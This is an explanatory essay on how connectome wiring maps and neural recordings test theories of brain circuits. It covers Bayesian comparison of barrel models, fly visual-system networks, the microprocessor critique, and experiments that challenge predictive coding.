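The first connectome, or wiring map, was of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) recount in *Connectomes* that it took a decade of tracing cells through printed microscope images with felt-tip pens. With better microscopes and machine learning, scientists have since produced complete maps of the fruit fly's central nervous system, which has about 400 times as many neurons, and partial maps of mouse cortex. Kyllmann and Keesey call such maps necessary but not sufficient. A map shows one animal at one moment, and the number of synapses between two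 neurons doesn't directly give the strength of their connection.

### Seven models of one circuit

Klinger, Motta and colleagues (2021), in *Cellular connectomes as arbiters of local circuit models in the cerebral cortex*, make the best case that wiring can decide between theories. They chose a barrel, a cluster of about 2,000 neurons in the part of a mouse's cortex that processes touch. Nobody is sure what a barrel computes, and theorists have proposed very different designs for circuits like it. Klinger and colleagues compared seven:

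- a random network, in which all pairs of excitatory neurons are equally likely to connect;
- a random network in which nearby neurons are more likely to connect;
- a layered network, in which signals pass from one group of neurons to the next;
- a synfire chain, in which pools of neurons activate one another in sequence;
- FEVER, a network whose connections keep the memory of a stimulus steady for seconds;
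- antiphase inhibition, in which inhibitory neurons mostly connect to neurons with opposite preferences;
- a self-organizing network, whose synapses change according to the relative timing of spikes.

Earlier measurements had ruled out some of these models in their original form. If one excitatory neuron in a barrel connects to another, the second connects back 15–35% of the time, whereas a strictly layered network has no connections back. Klinger and colleagues therefore added random connections within each layer of the layered model, and they also revised the synfire chain and FEVER. Lakatos would have called these changes revisions to the protective belt. They make sense here because the aim was to see whether wiring could distinguish between models that fit everything known so far. But if the wiring data favoured the layered model, they would support only its revised version.

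To compare the models by Bayes' rule, one would need the probability that each would produce the observed connectome. Nobody can calculate this directly for a network with about four million possible connections. Approximate Bayesian computation replaces the calculation with simulation:

1. Pick a model and random settings for it, such as two, three or four layers.
2. Generate a connectome from that model.
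3. Summarise it with a few statistics and measure how far they are from those of the observed connectome:
$$d = \sum_{k=1}^{6} \frac{\left|\gamma_k^{\text{sim}} - \gamma_k^{\text{obs}}\right|}{s_k}.$$
Here $\gamma_k$ is the $k$th statistic, and $s_k$ is its typical spread among simulated connectomes.
4. Keep the settings if $d$ is below a threshold and discard them otherwise.
5. After many repetitions, count the survivors from each model. Then vary the survivors' settings slightly and repeat with a lower threshold.

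Suppose that 10,000 simulations from each of two models leave 80 layered networks and 20 random ones (invented numbers). If the models were equally probable beforehand, the layered model now has a probability of 0.8.

Four of the six statistics measure how often neurons connect back to each other, compared with chance, within and between the excitatory and inhibitory populations. If 20% of possible connections exist, 20% of connections should have a partner in the other direction by chance, so an observed 30% gives a value of 1.5. The fifth measures how common closed loops of five connections are, which should be rare in layered networks and common in synfire chains. The sixth is the correlation between how many connections a neuron receives and how many it sends, which would be negative if the circuit had separate input and output cells. No single statistic could distinguish all seven models.

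Klinger and colleagues tested the method on artificial connectomes, so they knew which model was correct each time. With complete and error-free connectomes, the method always picked the right model. The researchers then rewired 15% of the connections at random to imitate tracing errors. When they ran the method on the assumption that the connectomes had no errors, its accuracy in three runs was 83.0%, 99.8% and 100%. When they allowed for errors, it was as accurate as it had been with the error-free connectomes.

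Mapping about 10% of the connectome was enough to tell the seven models apart, even with 25% errors. This would cut the human tracing work from as much as 180,000 hours to 18,000. The method worked when the traced neurons were scattered throughout the barrel, but when Klinger and colleagues simulated tracing everything in a cube with an eighth of the barrel's volume, accuracy dropped to 67%. For a smaller cube it was 17%, close to the 14% expected from guessing.

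The method can tolerate so many errors because each model has one connection rule for a whole population, and a modest sample is enough to identify that rule, as in an opinion poll. Testing a theory about the partners of particular neurons would require tracing those neurons accurately.

This comes close to an ideal severe test, because the experimenters can simulate every rival and count how often the method would choose a false model. But that count covers only the rivals on the list. When Klinger and colleagues left the true model off it, the method concentrated the probability on one or two similar models instead of spreading it evenly. A wrong model can therefore score far above the rest when the true one is missing. The models that ended with zero probability were almost always those least like the true one, so the method is more trustworthy when it rejects a model than when it selects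 one.

Klinger and colleagues also tested whether a network's wiring shows which task it was trained on. They trained recurrent networks either to distinguish textures or to remember sequences, and removed weak connections until 24% were left, a realistic share for a barrel. The six statistics then hardly distinguished the two groups. The researchers could identify the task, with about 85% accuracy, only when they also used the strengths of the connections and ignored the weakest half. This figure is rough because they had just four networks for each task.

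It is unclear whether anyone has yet applied the method to a measured barrel. Klinger and colleagues showed that it could work in principle, but a real barrel might resemble none of the seven models. Research on the fly is the best place to look for a test with real wiring.

### From a fly's wiring to its neurons' activity

*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the pathways that a fruit fly uses to see motion. The model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Electron microscopy supplied the connections and the number of synapses in each, and molecular data indicated which connections excite and which inhibit.

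Microscopy doesn't show how quickly a neuron reacts, its resting voltage or the strength of a single synapse. Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that these properties depend only on the types of the neurons involved, which left 734 unknown numbers. Without the connectome, there would have been well over a million unknowns. They set the 734 by training the network on film clips until a second, small network could compute the motion in each clip from the first network's activity.

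Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 versions of the model without any recordings of fly neurons, then compared the ten that did best at the task with the results of 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether a cell responds more strongly to brightening or to darkening for all 32 cell types where the answer is known. The best single version got 30 right. The models also identified the fly's known motion detectors, T4 and T5, and predicted that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones.

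Although the recordings were old, this is impressive evidence by Zahar's standard because nobody used them to build the model. But Lappalainen and colleagues chose to train the network to detect motion because biologists already knew that these pathways do so. For a barrel, they would have had to guess the task.

They also tested how much the wiring and the training each contributed. With the real wiring and random values for the unknowns, the model still predicted the preference for brightening or darkening, but predicted direction poorly. When it was trained with only a list of which cell types connect to which, it predicted activity poorly.

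A stricter control is to rewire the network. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) compares the same fly model with two rewired versions. One has random connections. In the other, each neuron keeps its number of incoming and outgoing connections but gets different partners. All the networks have the same number of neurons, connections and trainable parameters. If the real connectome does better than the random network but no better than the one with shuffled partners, its advantage comes from the number of connections each neuron has rather than from which neurons are connected.

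Even the real wiring and the right task did not determine some important facts. For example, the 50 versions disagreed about T4c, a cell type that detects upward motion in real flies.

| T4c cells in the model | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Prefer upward motion (correct) | 5.297 |
| Prefer downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The versions that had up and down reversed did only 0.4% worse at the task. They also had the wrong preferences in two types of cell that send signals to T4c. An experimenter could therefore rule out these versions by recording from T4c, and the remaining versions would get the other two cell types right as well.

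Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that their method worked partly because fly neurons have few connections. They tested this with artificial networks that classified handwritten digits. They kept each network's connections, treated their strengths as unknown and retrained it. When 10% of the possible connections existed, the retrained network's activity correlated with the original's at 0.85, compared with 0.38 when 80% existed. Adding noisy estimates of the strengths raised the correlation above 0.9 in every case. A barrel, where inhibitory neurons connect to more than half of their neighbours, may therefore be harder to model than the fly's visual system unless researchers can also estimate the strengths.

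### How one wiring diagram can behave in two ways

A circuit with two neurons is enough to show why the unknown properties matter. Each neuron receives a constant input of 1 and inhibits the other. Their activities $r_1$ and $r_2$ settle where

$$r_1 = g\max(0,\,1-r_2), \qquad r_2 = g\max(0,\,1-r_1),$$

and the gain $g$ is how strongly a neuron responds to its input. If $g = 0.5$, both neurons settle at $1/3$, whatever their starting activity. If $g = 2$, the neuron that starts slightly ahead rises to 2 and silences the other, so the circuit remembers which one was ahead. One version is a balance and the other is a switch, but their connectomes are identical. To tell them apart, it's enough to record from one neuron, because a reading of $1/3$ means a balance and a reading of 2 or 0 means a switch.

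Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of this for large networks. A teacher network stands in for the brain, and a student network has the same connections but not the teacher's gains and other single-neuron properties. They trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons, then checked its predictions for the rest. Two of the teachers had real fly wiring, one from a circuit that controls a larva's movements and the other from the system that tracks which way an adult fly is facing.

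A small number of recorded neurons was enough to predict the others well above chance, but without the connectome the student failed to predict them. The number of recordings needed depends on the dimensionality of the activity (the number of independent patterns that combine to produce it), not on the total number of neurons. If the activity of 10,000 neurons combined only three patterns, a handful of well-chosen recordings might be enough. Experimenters can also use the theory to choose which neurons to record from first.

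The teacher was the same kind of network as the student, so settings that matched it always existed. Real neurons may differ from model neurons in ways that no choice of gain can reproduce. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) also reports that neurons with very different internal properties can behave alike in isolation but react differently to the same disturbance. A student that predicts a circuit's normal activity could therefore be wrong about the effects of a drug or an injury.

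Modellers of the mouse brain are now combining wiring with recordings of neural activity too. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) builds recurrent networks from the positions, connections and activity of nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons in MICrONS, a dataset that maps a piece of mouse visual cortex. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, such networks do better on decision-making tasks than networks without these constraints. This suggests that cortical wiring is a good starting point for training, but it's weak evidence about how mice make decisions, since a network can do well at a task without solving it the way a mouse does.

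### Predicting function from wiring alone

Researchers have sometimes correctly guessed a circuit's function from its wiring. Kyllmann and Keesey describe two types of inhibitory cell in the fly, TuTuA1 and TuTuA2. The first receives signals from LC10a cells and inhibits LC10c cells, while the second does the reverse. LC10a and LC10c therefore inhibit each other through intermediaries, much like the two neurons in the equations. From the connectome, researchers predicted that this circuit acts as a switch for information about fly-sized objects, and that the fly's aggressive state should influence it. Later experiments found that aggression did depend on the switch. The wiring alone didn't guarantee a switch, because with low gains the circuit would have acted as a balance.

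In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted from the connections of six cell types in the fly's visual system that they take part in form vision (the perception of shapes) and respond to the local orientation of what the fly sees. According to Kyllmann and Keesey, recordings from living flies later confirmed the prediction for the three Dm3 types. Seung had published the prediction before those recordings, and it could easily have been false, so this is the sort of success Lakatos wanted from a research programme.

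A review of what connectomes are good for tends to feature successes, and nobody seems to have counted the failed predictions. It would be useful to know the success rate of predictions that researchers register before anyone records from the cells.

The same wiring can also suggest opposite conclusions. Analyses of the fly connectome as a graph find short paths between almost any two neurons, which could mean that signals spread easily through the whole brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* instead models the activity that the wiring would support, and finds small, independent groups of neurons, where stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. The two approaches rely on different auxiliary hypotheses about how well signals persist as they pass through several neurons. A more accurate map won't settle this, but stimulating neurons in a living fly and measuring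 how far the effects spread might.

### The microprocessor test

In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording published the best-known argument against relying on wiring, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They studied the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early home computers and games consoles and that engineers already understood. Enthusiasts had reconstructed the complete wiring of its roughly 3,500 transistors, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip and record from every part. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours and applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the chip.

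One method was to make lesions by disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each of the three games would still start. Many lesions made no difference and many others stopped all three games, but some stopped only one. The chip's transistors form simple parts, such as circuits that add two numbers, and a game fails if it needs a part that the lesion has broken. The usual logic of lesion studies would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that a transistor needed only by *Donkey Kong* is specialized for that game.

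Jonas and Kording got similarly misleading results from other methods. Some transistors were most active at a particular brightness of the last pixel drawn, as if they were cells tuned to light, but they learned little from this about what the transistors do. An algorithm that grouped transistors by their connections found some real structure, but they judged that it fell far short of explaining how the chip works.

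A common reply is that a chip is an unfair proxy for a brain. Evolution didn't design brains with neat, interchangeable parts. Brains work in parallel, with noisy components, and usually survive the loss of a single neuron, whereas one broken transistor can crash a computer. A general-purpose processor is also especially hard to study this way, because what it does depends largely on a program in memory. The same wiring runs all three games, so we shouldn't expect to find anything specific to *Donkey Kong* in it. This problem is probably smaller for a fly's motion detectors, since much of what they do seems to depend on their connections.

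Another reply is that the experiments were poor neuroscience. A competent experimenter would go beyond three complicated behaviours, look for simpler tasks such as adding or storing a number, and form and test hypotheses.

Jonas and Kording acknowledged that brains and processors differ in many ways, but argued that a processor should be easier to understand than a brain, so methods that fail on a processor need some justification before we trust them on a brain. That seems right as a criticism of the methods, because a lesion result that looks equally convincing whether or not the part is specialised is a weak test of specialisation.

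"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" is a weaker criticism of connectomes, because Jonas and Kording's simulation ran the games. Once they had the wiring, the behaviour of the transistors and the program, they could predict everything the chip did, but they lacked a description of the computation that a person could understand. Even a perfect simulation of a fly could leave us without such a description. Kyllmann and Keesey use the microprocessor to argue for connectomes, since nobody could hope to reverse-engineer a chip without a wiring diagram.

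### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

Theories of learning also have to explain where the wiring comes from. On one view, the cortex is a general-purpose learner, and an area becomes visual because it receives signals from the eyes. On another, each area develops a specialised circuit mostly under genetic control. One could test these views by sending visual signals to an area that does not normally receive them.

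Mriganka Sur and his co-workers did this in experiments on ferrets from the late 1980s to 2000. In newborn animals, they destroyed the structures that carry sound signals to the auditory part of the thalamus, the brain's relay station for the senses. They also removed some of the usual targets of nerve fibres from the eye. The fibres instead grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

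Cells in the auditory cortex came to respond to light. Many responded most strongly to edges of a particular orientation and were tuned about as sharply as cells in visual cortex. Cells tuned to similar orientations formed clusters. The connections within the auditory cortex also became more like those of visual cortex.

In 2000 the group also tested what the animals perceived. They rewired only one side of the brain and trained the ferrets to go to one spout when they heard a sound and to another when they saw a light that reached only the normal side. When the group then showed the light to the rewired side, the ferrets mostly went to the light spout. The ferrets apparently saw the light rather than heard it, though less sharply than usual.

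People who favour general-purpose learning take this as strong support for their view. If every area had its own fixed circuit, auditory cortex should have been poor at processing signals from the eye. AI researchers have also cited the ferret experiments as a reason to look for one learning algorithm behind many abilities.

Those who favour built-in specialisation can point out that the map of orientations in the rewired cortex was less orderly than in normal visual cortex, so the tissue wasn't completely interchangeable. The areas also begin to differ in gene activity before birth. And visual and auditory cortex may have had similar circuits to begin with. If so, the experiment shows that one early sensory area can replace another, but not that either could learn grammar.

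The ferret experiment counts heavily against the strict version of built-in specialisation, because the tissue did something that version rules out. But a mixed theory, in which areas share a basic circuit and have some built-in differences, predicts both the new abilities and the untidy map. The experiment also can't show that the cortex learned from what the ferrets saw, because nerve cells in the eye are active before a young animal can see, and that activity could have organised some of the connections.

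### Why visual cortex has the connections it has

Another way to explain wiring is to ask what it would be good for. Klavinskis-Whiting, Fristed and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex*, trained a recurrent network on wildlife films to predict the next frame, 40 milliseconds ahead. If $v_t$ is the frame at time $t$ and $\hat{v}_t$ is the network's prediction of the frame after it, training minimised

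$$\sum_t \lVert \hat{v}_t - v_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_w |w|.$$

The second term penalizes connections by adding up the sizes of all the weights $w$. No part of the objective specifies how the units should connect to one another.

After training, the connections followed several rules that experimenters had found in mouse V1. Excitatory units that preferred the same orientation were more likely to connect. Distant units connected more often if their receptive fields lay along the line of the edge they preferred. Units that detected motion in one direction received excitation mainly from units with receptive fields behind the movement, and inhibition from units with receptive fields ahead of it.

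A match of this kind would mean little if any sensible objective produced it, so Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues trained the same architecture in three other ways and compared the results with mouse data. Higher scores in this table mean better matches.

| Training objective | Match with V1 connections | Prediction of V1 activity |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next frame | 0.68 | 0.242 |
| Remove noise from the current frame | 0.49 | 0.222 |
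| Fill in missing patches | 0.48 | 0.187 |
| Reproduce the current frame with little activity | 0.25 | 0.206 |

Here the wiring was more informative than the activity. Predicting the next frame and removing noise gave activity scores that did not differ significantly, but very different connection scores. VGG-19, a feedforward network trained to recognise objects, predicted V1 activity better than any of these models (a score of 0.296). But it has no sideways connections, so it can't be an accurate model of how V1 neurons connect to one another.

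Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues also found no significant correlation between the two scores, and concluded that a network can predict activity without having realistic connections. VGG-19 is good evidence for this conclusion, but the lack of a significant correlation is weak evidence because it rests on only four networks.

The rival objectives did worse in this comparison, but some of the rules don't favour prediction over its rivals. Other researchers' sparse coding models, which represent each picture with as few active units as possible, have also reproduced the tendency of similar neurons to connect and, with moving pictures, the asymmetry between excitation and inhibition. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, the 2025 report on the MICrONS data, reports that neurons with similar responses tend to connect across several layers and visual areas.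 That makes the rule more general, but it doesn't help much to choose between objectives that all predict it. The case for temporal prediction depends on its matching many rules at once and on no untried objective doing better, as in the contest between models of a barrel.

The timing of the prediction also supports the theory. In a second set of films, the network's connections matched V1's best when it predicted about 33 milliseconds ahead, and less well at shorter or longer intervals. If training on films in any way were enough to produce realistic connections, the interval shouldn't matter much.

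However, mice may not acquire these connections by learning to predict. In mice raised in the dark, neurons with similar preferences still tend to connect, although the link between connections and shared responses to natural films is weaker. Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues think innate development produces much of the pattern and experience then refines it. Evolution could have favoured wiring that is good for prediction even if no synapse follows a rule that reduces prediction errors.

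The match also gives little evidence about the learning rule. Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues trained their network with backpropagation, but they point out that other rules might produce similar connections. A connectome records the wiring at one moment, so it doesn't show how the connections changed. It can still test whether the wiring a rule requires is present. Standard backpropagation, for example, needs a return path that delivers a separate error signal to each neuron, with strengths that mirror the forward connections. An anatomist could look for such paths.

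Recordings already give some support to part of this requirement. MIT's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn* (2026) reports evidence that the brain sends targeted feedback to individual neurons during learning, so that each can change its activity in the right direction. This weakens the objection that brains can't deliver such specific signals. Other learning rules could use the same feedback, so the evidence doesn't single out backpropagation. Theories that give prediction errors a central role in the cortex make more specific claims, including which layers should carry the errors, and experimenters can check these layer by layer.

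## Predictive coding and its rivals as theories of cortex

Predictive coding, the best-known theory of this kind, holds that the cortex constantly predicts its own input and that its areas mostly send one another the errors in those predictions. Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published an influential version for the visual system in 1999. Critics have since complained that the theory can explain any result, but two neuroscientists have tested a pair of detailed versions and rejected both.

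Let $x$ be the activity that a brain area receives, $r$ its current estimate of what is causing that activity, and $f(r)$ the activity it should receive if the estimate is right. The prediction error is

$$e = x - f(r).$$

The area then adjusts $r$ to reduce the precision-weighted error $\tfrac{1}{2}\pi e^2$, where the precision $\pi$ is high if the input is reliable and low if it is noisy. A small step of size $\eta$ in the right direction gives

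$$r_{\text{new}} = r + \eta\,\pi\,f'(r)\,e,$$

where $f'(r)$ is how fast the prediction changes with the estimate.

Suppose $r$ is the estimated brightness of a lamp, and a cell's activity should be twice the brightness, so $f(r) = 2r$. If the estimate is 3, the predicted activity is 6. The cell's actual activity is 10, so the error is 4. With $\eta = 0.1$ and precision $\pi = 1$, the estimate rises by $0.1 \times 1 \times 2 \times 4 = 0.8$ to 3.8. The new prediction is 7.6, and the error falls to 2.4. In fog, the precision might be 0.25. The estimate would then rise by 0.2, and the error would fall only to 3.6.

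In the full theory, the estimate $r$ in one area is also the input that a higher area predicts, so $r$ has to balance errors from below against errors from above. Learning is slower than this balancing. If $f(r) = wr$, learning changes the weight $w$ in proportion to $e \times r$, so the same lamp causes a smaller error next time. A synapse could make this change using only the activity of the two cells it connects, which makes the theory attractive to biologists.

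### A theory that fits both larger and smaller responses

When people hear a series of identical tones and then a different one, electrodes on the scalp record a larger response to the odd tone. A word that doesn't fit its sentence has a similar effect. Predictive coding explains both easily, because an expected stimulus leaves little prediction error to signal.

But expected stimuli can also evoke larger responses. In a 1991 experiment by George Mangun and Steven Hillyard, a cue pointed to one side of a screen, and early brain responses were generally larger when a target then appeared on that side. In a more recent study, people looked for a famous face among faces shown at 7.5 per second. The famous face appeared 12 times in a block and most of the others only once, yet it evoked a large response and the others evoked hardly any.

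Defenders of the theory explain such results by precision, a weight that multiplies the prediction error and that they identify with attention. Suppose an expected stimulus leaves an error of 2 and an unexpected one leaves an error of 8. If both have a precision of 1, the unexpected stimulus evokes the larger response. If people attend to the expected stimulus and its precision rises to 5, the weighted errors are 10 and 8, so the expected stimulus evokes the larger response.

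In *Is Predictive Coding Falsifiable?* (2023), Bowman, Collins and colleagues accept that this is a threat. If researchers can raise the precision whenever an expected stimulus evokes the larger response, no pattern of large and small responses can count against the theory. The threat is worse because precision has come to mean several things: how noisy the input is, how closely someone attends to it and, at times, how much they expect it. When precision means expectation, expecting a stimulus both shrinks the error and increases its weight, so the theory doesn't predict whether the response will grow or shrink.

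They argue that the theory is falsifiable all the same, because precision should affect more than the size of a response. They simulated a small circuit in which precision works as a gain. The rate at which a neuron's voltage changes in response to a given current is

$$\rho = \tau + (1-\tau)(1 - e^{-\pi}),$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and $\tau$ is the basic rate, 0.05. With a precision of zero, $\rho$ is 0.05, and the circuit responds more strongly to the unexpected stimulus. At a precision of 0.54 for the expected stimulus, that stimulus evokes a much larger response than the unexpected one. But $\rho$ is then about 0.45, nine times as high, so the response also comes sooner and is over faster.

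According to Bowman and colleagues, the following findings would therefore count against the theory:

- An expected stimulus evokes a larger response than an unexpected one, but the response doesn't peak any earlier.
- The larger response doesn't shift towards higher frequencies either.
- Attention and noise in the stimulus affect the response in different ways, or have different ceilings, although both are supposed to work by changing precision.

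The first two would fit a rival theory in which the brain simply activates more neurons for an expected stimulus. In the simulation, activating more neurons made the response larger but did not change its timing or main frequency.

The evidence on timing comes from a 2020 study of degraded speech by some of the same researchers. Between about 250 and 350 milliseconds after a sound, people who were paying attention responded more strongly to expected speech. Precision would require the response to come earlier, but Bowman and colleagues report that it didn't. The data were two to four times as probable if prediction and attention had no joint effect on timing as they were if there was one. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is weak. The study was also not designed to measure timing. Even a factor of four would only lower the probability of a joint effect from 0.9 to 0.69.

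An experiment from 2000 on attention and noise is consistent with predictive coding. Four people judged the orientation of a pattern, and a cue to its location helped a lot when the picture was noisy but hardly at all when it was clear. Predictive coding can explain this if precision is already at its maximum for clear pictures, so that attention can't raise it further. But Barbara Dosher and Zhong-Lin Lu, who ran the experiment, had explained the result with a different model of attention, so it doesn't favour predictive coding much.

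Repetition turned out to be a poor test of Bowman and colleagues' circuit, because the circuit can produce either a sustained response or one that fades. Real responses to a flashing light settle into a steady rhythm not much weaker than the first response, although one might expect them to fade as the light becomes predictable. The circuit did the same when it was presented with 45 repeated stimuli. But when Bowman and colleagues made its predictions stronger and longer-lasting, the response nearly vanished, and removing a limit on excitation made it vanish completely.

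The timing test has a similar but smaller weakness. It tests predictive coding together with the auxiliary hypothesis that precision makes neurons respond faster. A defender could drop that hypothesis and say instead that precision recruits more neurons. This would explain a larger response with unchanged timing, but it would mean adopting the rival's mechanism. Bowman and colleagues also argue against a rather ambitious claim, that predictive coding explains everything the brain does. They find it hard to dispute that the brain makes predictions, and an expected stimulus with a large, late response wouldn't refute that.

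### Two circuits with opposite signs

Scalp recordings combine the activity of huge numbers of cells. Vasilevskaya and Keller (2026), in *A Functional Influence Based Circuit Motif*, ran a much more specific test by activating chosen cell types in the visual cortex of mice. The journal *eLife* published their preprint with its reviews in May and a revised version in August.

The cortex is a sheet with six layers. Many versions of predictive coding place the cells that compute errors in layer 2/3, near the surface, and the cells that hold the estimate $r$ deeper down, in layer 5. Cells in layer 2/3 are nearly silent at rest, so they can't signal a negative error by firing less. The theory therefore needs two types:

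$$e^{+} = T - P, \qquad e^{-} = P - T.$$

Here $P$ is the prediction and $T$ is the teaching signal, the activity that the brain compares with the prediction. Positive error cells fire when there is more input than predicted, and negative error cells fire when there is less.

The two variants differ in the role they give layer 5. In the hierarchical variant, which goes back to Rao and Ballard, the estimate in layer 5 is the teaching signal ($T$) for the error cells above it. In the non-hierarchical variant, which Keller proposed with Thomas Mrsic-Flogel in 2018, it is the prediction ($P$). The variants therefore predict opposite signs for every connection between layer 5 and the error cells. If layer 5 supplies $T$, more activity there should excite positive error cells and inhibit negative ones. The positive error cells should inhibit layer 5, because that brings $T$ back down towards $P$.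 If layer 5 supplies $P$, it should inhibit the positive error cells, and they should excite it.

To find the error cells, Vasilevskaya and Keller put mice on a ball in front of a screen showing a tunnel. The tunnel walls moved past as a mouse ran, but about every 12 seconds they froze for a second while the mouse kept running, so it saw less movement than it should have predicted. They classified the 15% of layer 2/3 cells that responded most to these freezes as negative error cells, and the 15% that responded most to striped patterns that appeared without warning as positive error cells. Using 10% or 20% instead didn't change the results.

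The mice also carried a protein that makes a neuron fire in red light. Each group of mice had it in one of three types of deep cell: layer 5 cells that connect to other parts of the cortex, layer 5 cells that send signals out of it, or layer 6 cells. The experimenters switched these cells on for a second at a time and recorded from layer 2/3. Because the mice might also respond to seeing the light, the experimenters tested mice without the protein and shone a light outside the recording window. The mice did seem to see it, but these responses were much smaller than those produced by the deep cells and occurred in different cells.

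All three types of deep cell excited the positive error cells and inhibited the negative ones, as the hierarchical variant predicts. Vasilevskaya and Keller then tested the effect of error cells on deep cells, using genetic switches that put the light-sensitive protein mainly into one type of error cell or the other. This time the pattern of excitation and inhibition matched the non-hierarchical variant.

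| Influence | Hierarchical variant | Non-hierarchical variant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep cells on positive error cells | Excite | Inhibit | Excite |
| Deep cells on negative error cells | Inhibit | Excite | Inhibit |
| Positive error cells on layer 5 | Inhibit | Excite | Tended to excite |
| Negative error cells on layer 5 | Excite | Inhibit | Inhibit |

This result rules out both variants. In each, the loop between the layers corrects errors, so the influences in the two directions must have opposite signs. In the mice, they had the same sign. Suppose the prediction is 5 and layer 5's activity is 6, so the positive error is 1. If the error cells inhibit layer 5 by half the error, its activity drops to 5.5, but if they excite it by the same amount, its activity rises to 6.5 and the error grows.

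The evidence that deep cells affect error cells is stronger than the evidence for the reverse. Three types of deep cell gave the same result, which also held for other orientations of the stripes and for a tunnel in which the walls moved the wrong way. The evidence for the reverse effect comes from eight mice in two groups and only one type of layer 5 cell, and the effect of the positive error cells was only a trend. But the inhibition by negative error cells is enough to contradict the hierarchical variant.

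### The experimenters' caveats and the reviews

Vasilevskaya and Keller concluded that either both variants are wrong or the cells that hold the estimate are not in the deep layers. They also listed three reasons the results could be misleading, one being that the experiment may have missed a type of cell with the opposite influence, which is most likely for the signals from layer 2/3 to layer 5.

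Switching on a whole population could also hide its normal effect. If each neuron excites a few partners and inhibits many others around them, the experimenters would mostly have seen the inhibition, and the true signs would be the reverse of those they measured. If this happened in both directions, the loop would still fail to correct errors and both variants would still be wrong, but if it happened in only one, one of the variants would fit after all. Vasilevskaya and Keller think such a reversal is unlikely, because they would expect it to produce mixed responses rather than clean ones, but they say that settling the question would require reconstructing the wiring with an electron microscope. The third caveat is that some of the influence may travel by indirect routes, which they think matters little because the variants make claims about the overall influence.

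*eLife*'s editors called the work "fundamental" and the evidence against both variants "convincing", and asked for a more explicit comparison of theories. One reviewer questioned whether the most responsive 15% of cells were error cells, since nobody had first checked that each one stayed quiet when a prediction was correct. Vasilevskaya and Keller replied that poor selection should have blurred the difference between the two groups, and that it is hard to see how it could have produced a strong one. This is a good defence of the effect's existence but a weaker defence of the label "error cells", because two groups of cells could differ sharply in their connections without either computing an error.

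### Predicting layer 5 instead of the world

The signals from the deep layers looked like a teaching signal, so Vasilevskaya and Keller wondered whether layer 2/3 predicts the activity of layer 5 rather than the input from the eyes. They showed mice a blank grey screen while the laser stimulated layer 5, more strongly the faster the mouse ran. Then they switched the laser off for a second at random moments. Layer 2/3 responded much as it had when the tunnel froze, and in broadly the same cells. Replaying the same pattern of laser light regardless of how the mouse was running didn't have this effect.

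They also stimulated one type of cell in layer 4, which passes on signals from the eyes. If sensory input were the teaching signal, this should have affected the two types of error cell in opposite ways, but it did not.

From this, Vasilevskaya and Keller propose that the cortex resembles a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a design for AI systems that Yann LeCun described in 2022. A JEPA has two networks, called encoders, each of which turns its input into an internal representation. A predictor then uses one representation to predict the other. If $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the two representations and $g$ is the predictor, the error is

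$$e = z_B - g(z_A),$$

whereas in predictive coding it is $x - f(r)$, with the input itself as the target. A JEPA for pictures of a street can learn to predict that there will be a tree without having to predict every leaf. In the proposal for the cortex, the upper layers are one encoder, the deep layers are the other, and the error cells in layer 2/3 compare layer 5's activity with a prediction of it. The error mainly guides learning, so it no longer has to correct layer 5's activity straight away.

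A more elaborate form of predictive coding could also fit the data if each area contained two circuits with opposite roles and the experiment had found half of each. Vasilevskaya and Keller consider this unlikely. Like other forms of predictive coding, it implies that layer 5 is driven mostly by the layer 2/3 cells directly above it, but some drugs change activity across layer 5 without a matching change in layer 2/3.

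### Refutation, revision or anomaly

For a falsificationist, this is close to a model case. The two variants made opposite predictions, an experiment could show either to be wrong, and one of the people who had proposed the non-hierarchical variant accepted the result. But the experiment refuted each variant only in combination with assumptions about which cells do what. The least secure assumption is that the deep layers hold the estimate, which researchers have assumed mainly on anatomical grounds. Suppose that, before the experiment, this assumption had a probability of 0.7 and predictive coding had one of 0.8. Under the Bayesian rule for blaming auxiliary hypotheses, the probability of predictive coding would fall to 0.55, a serious loss that still leaves the general theory slightly more likely true than false.

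Vasilevskaya and Keller kept the error cells in layer 2/3 and the idea that the cortex learns by comparing predictions with a target, but they changed the target. In Lakatos's terms, this revises the protective belt if the theory's hard core is "the cortex computes prediction errors", but abandons the hard core if it is "the cortex predicts its sensory input". The theory's supporters have never had to choose between the two. Vasilevskaya and Keller treat the change as a change of theory and conclude that the usual forms of predictive coding are inadequate.

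The revision is theoretical progress, whatever it is called, because it makes new predictions. Silencing layer 2/3 in a familiar setting should barely change layer 5 activity or the animal's behaviour, but it should impair learning in layer 5. Connections in the error circuit of layer 2/3 should change more readily than those in the deep layers. Some cells in layer 2/3 or layer 4 should also hold the upper network's own estimate.

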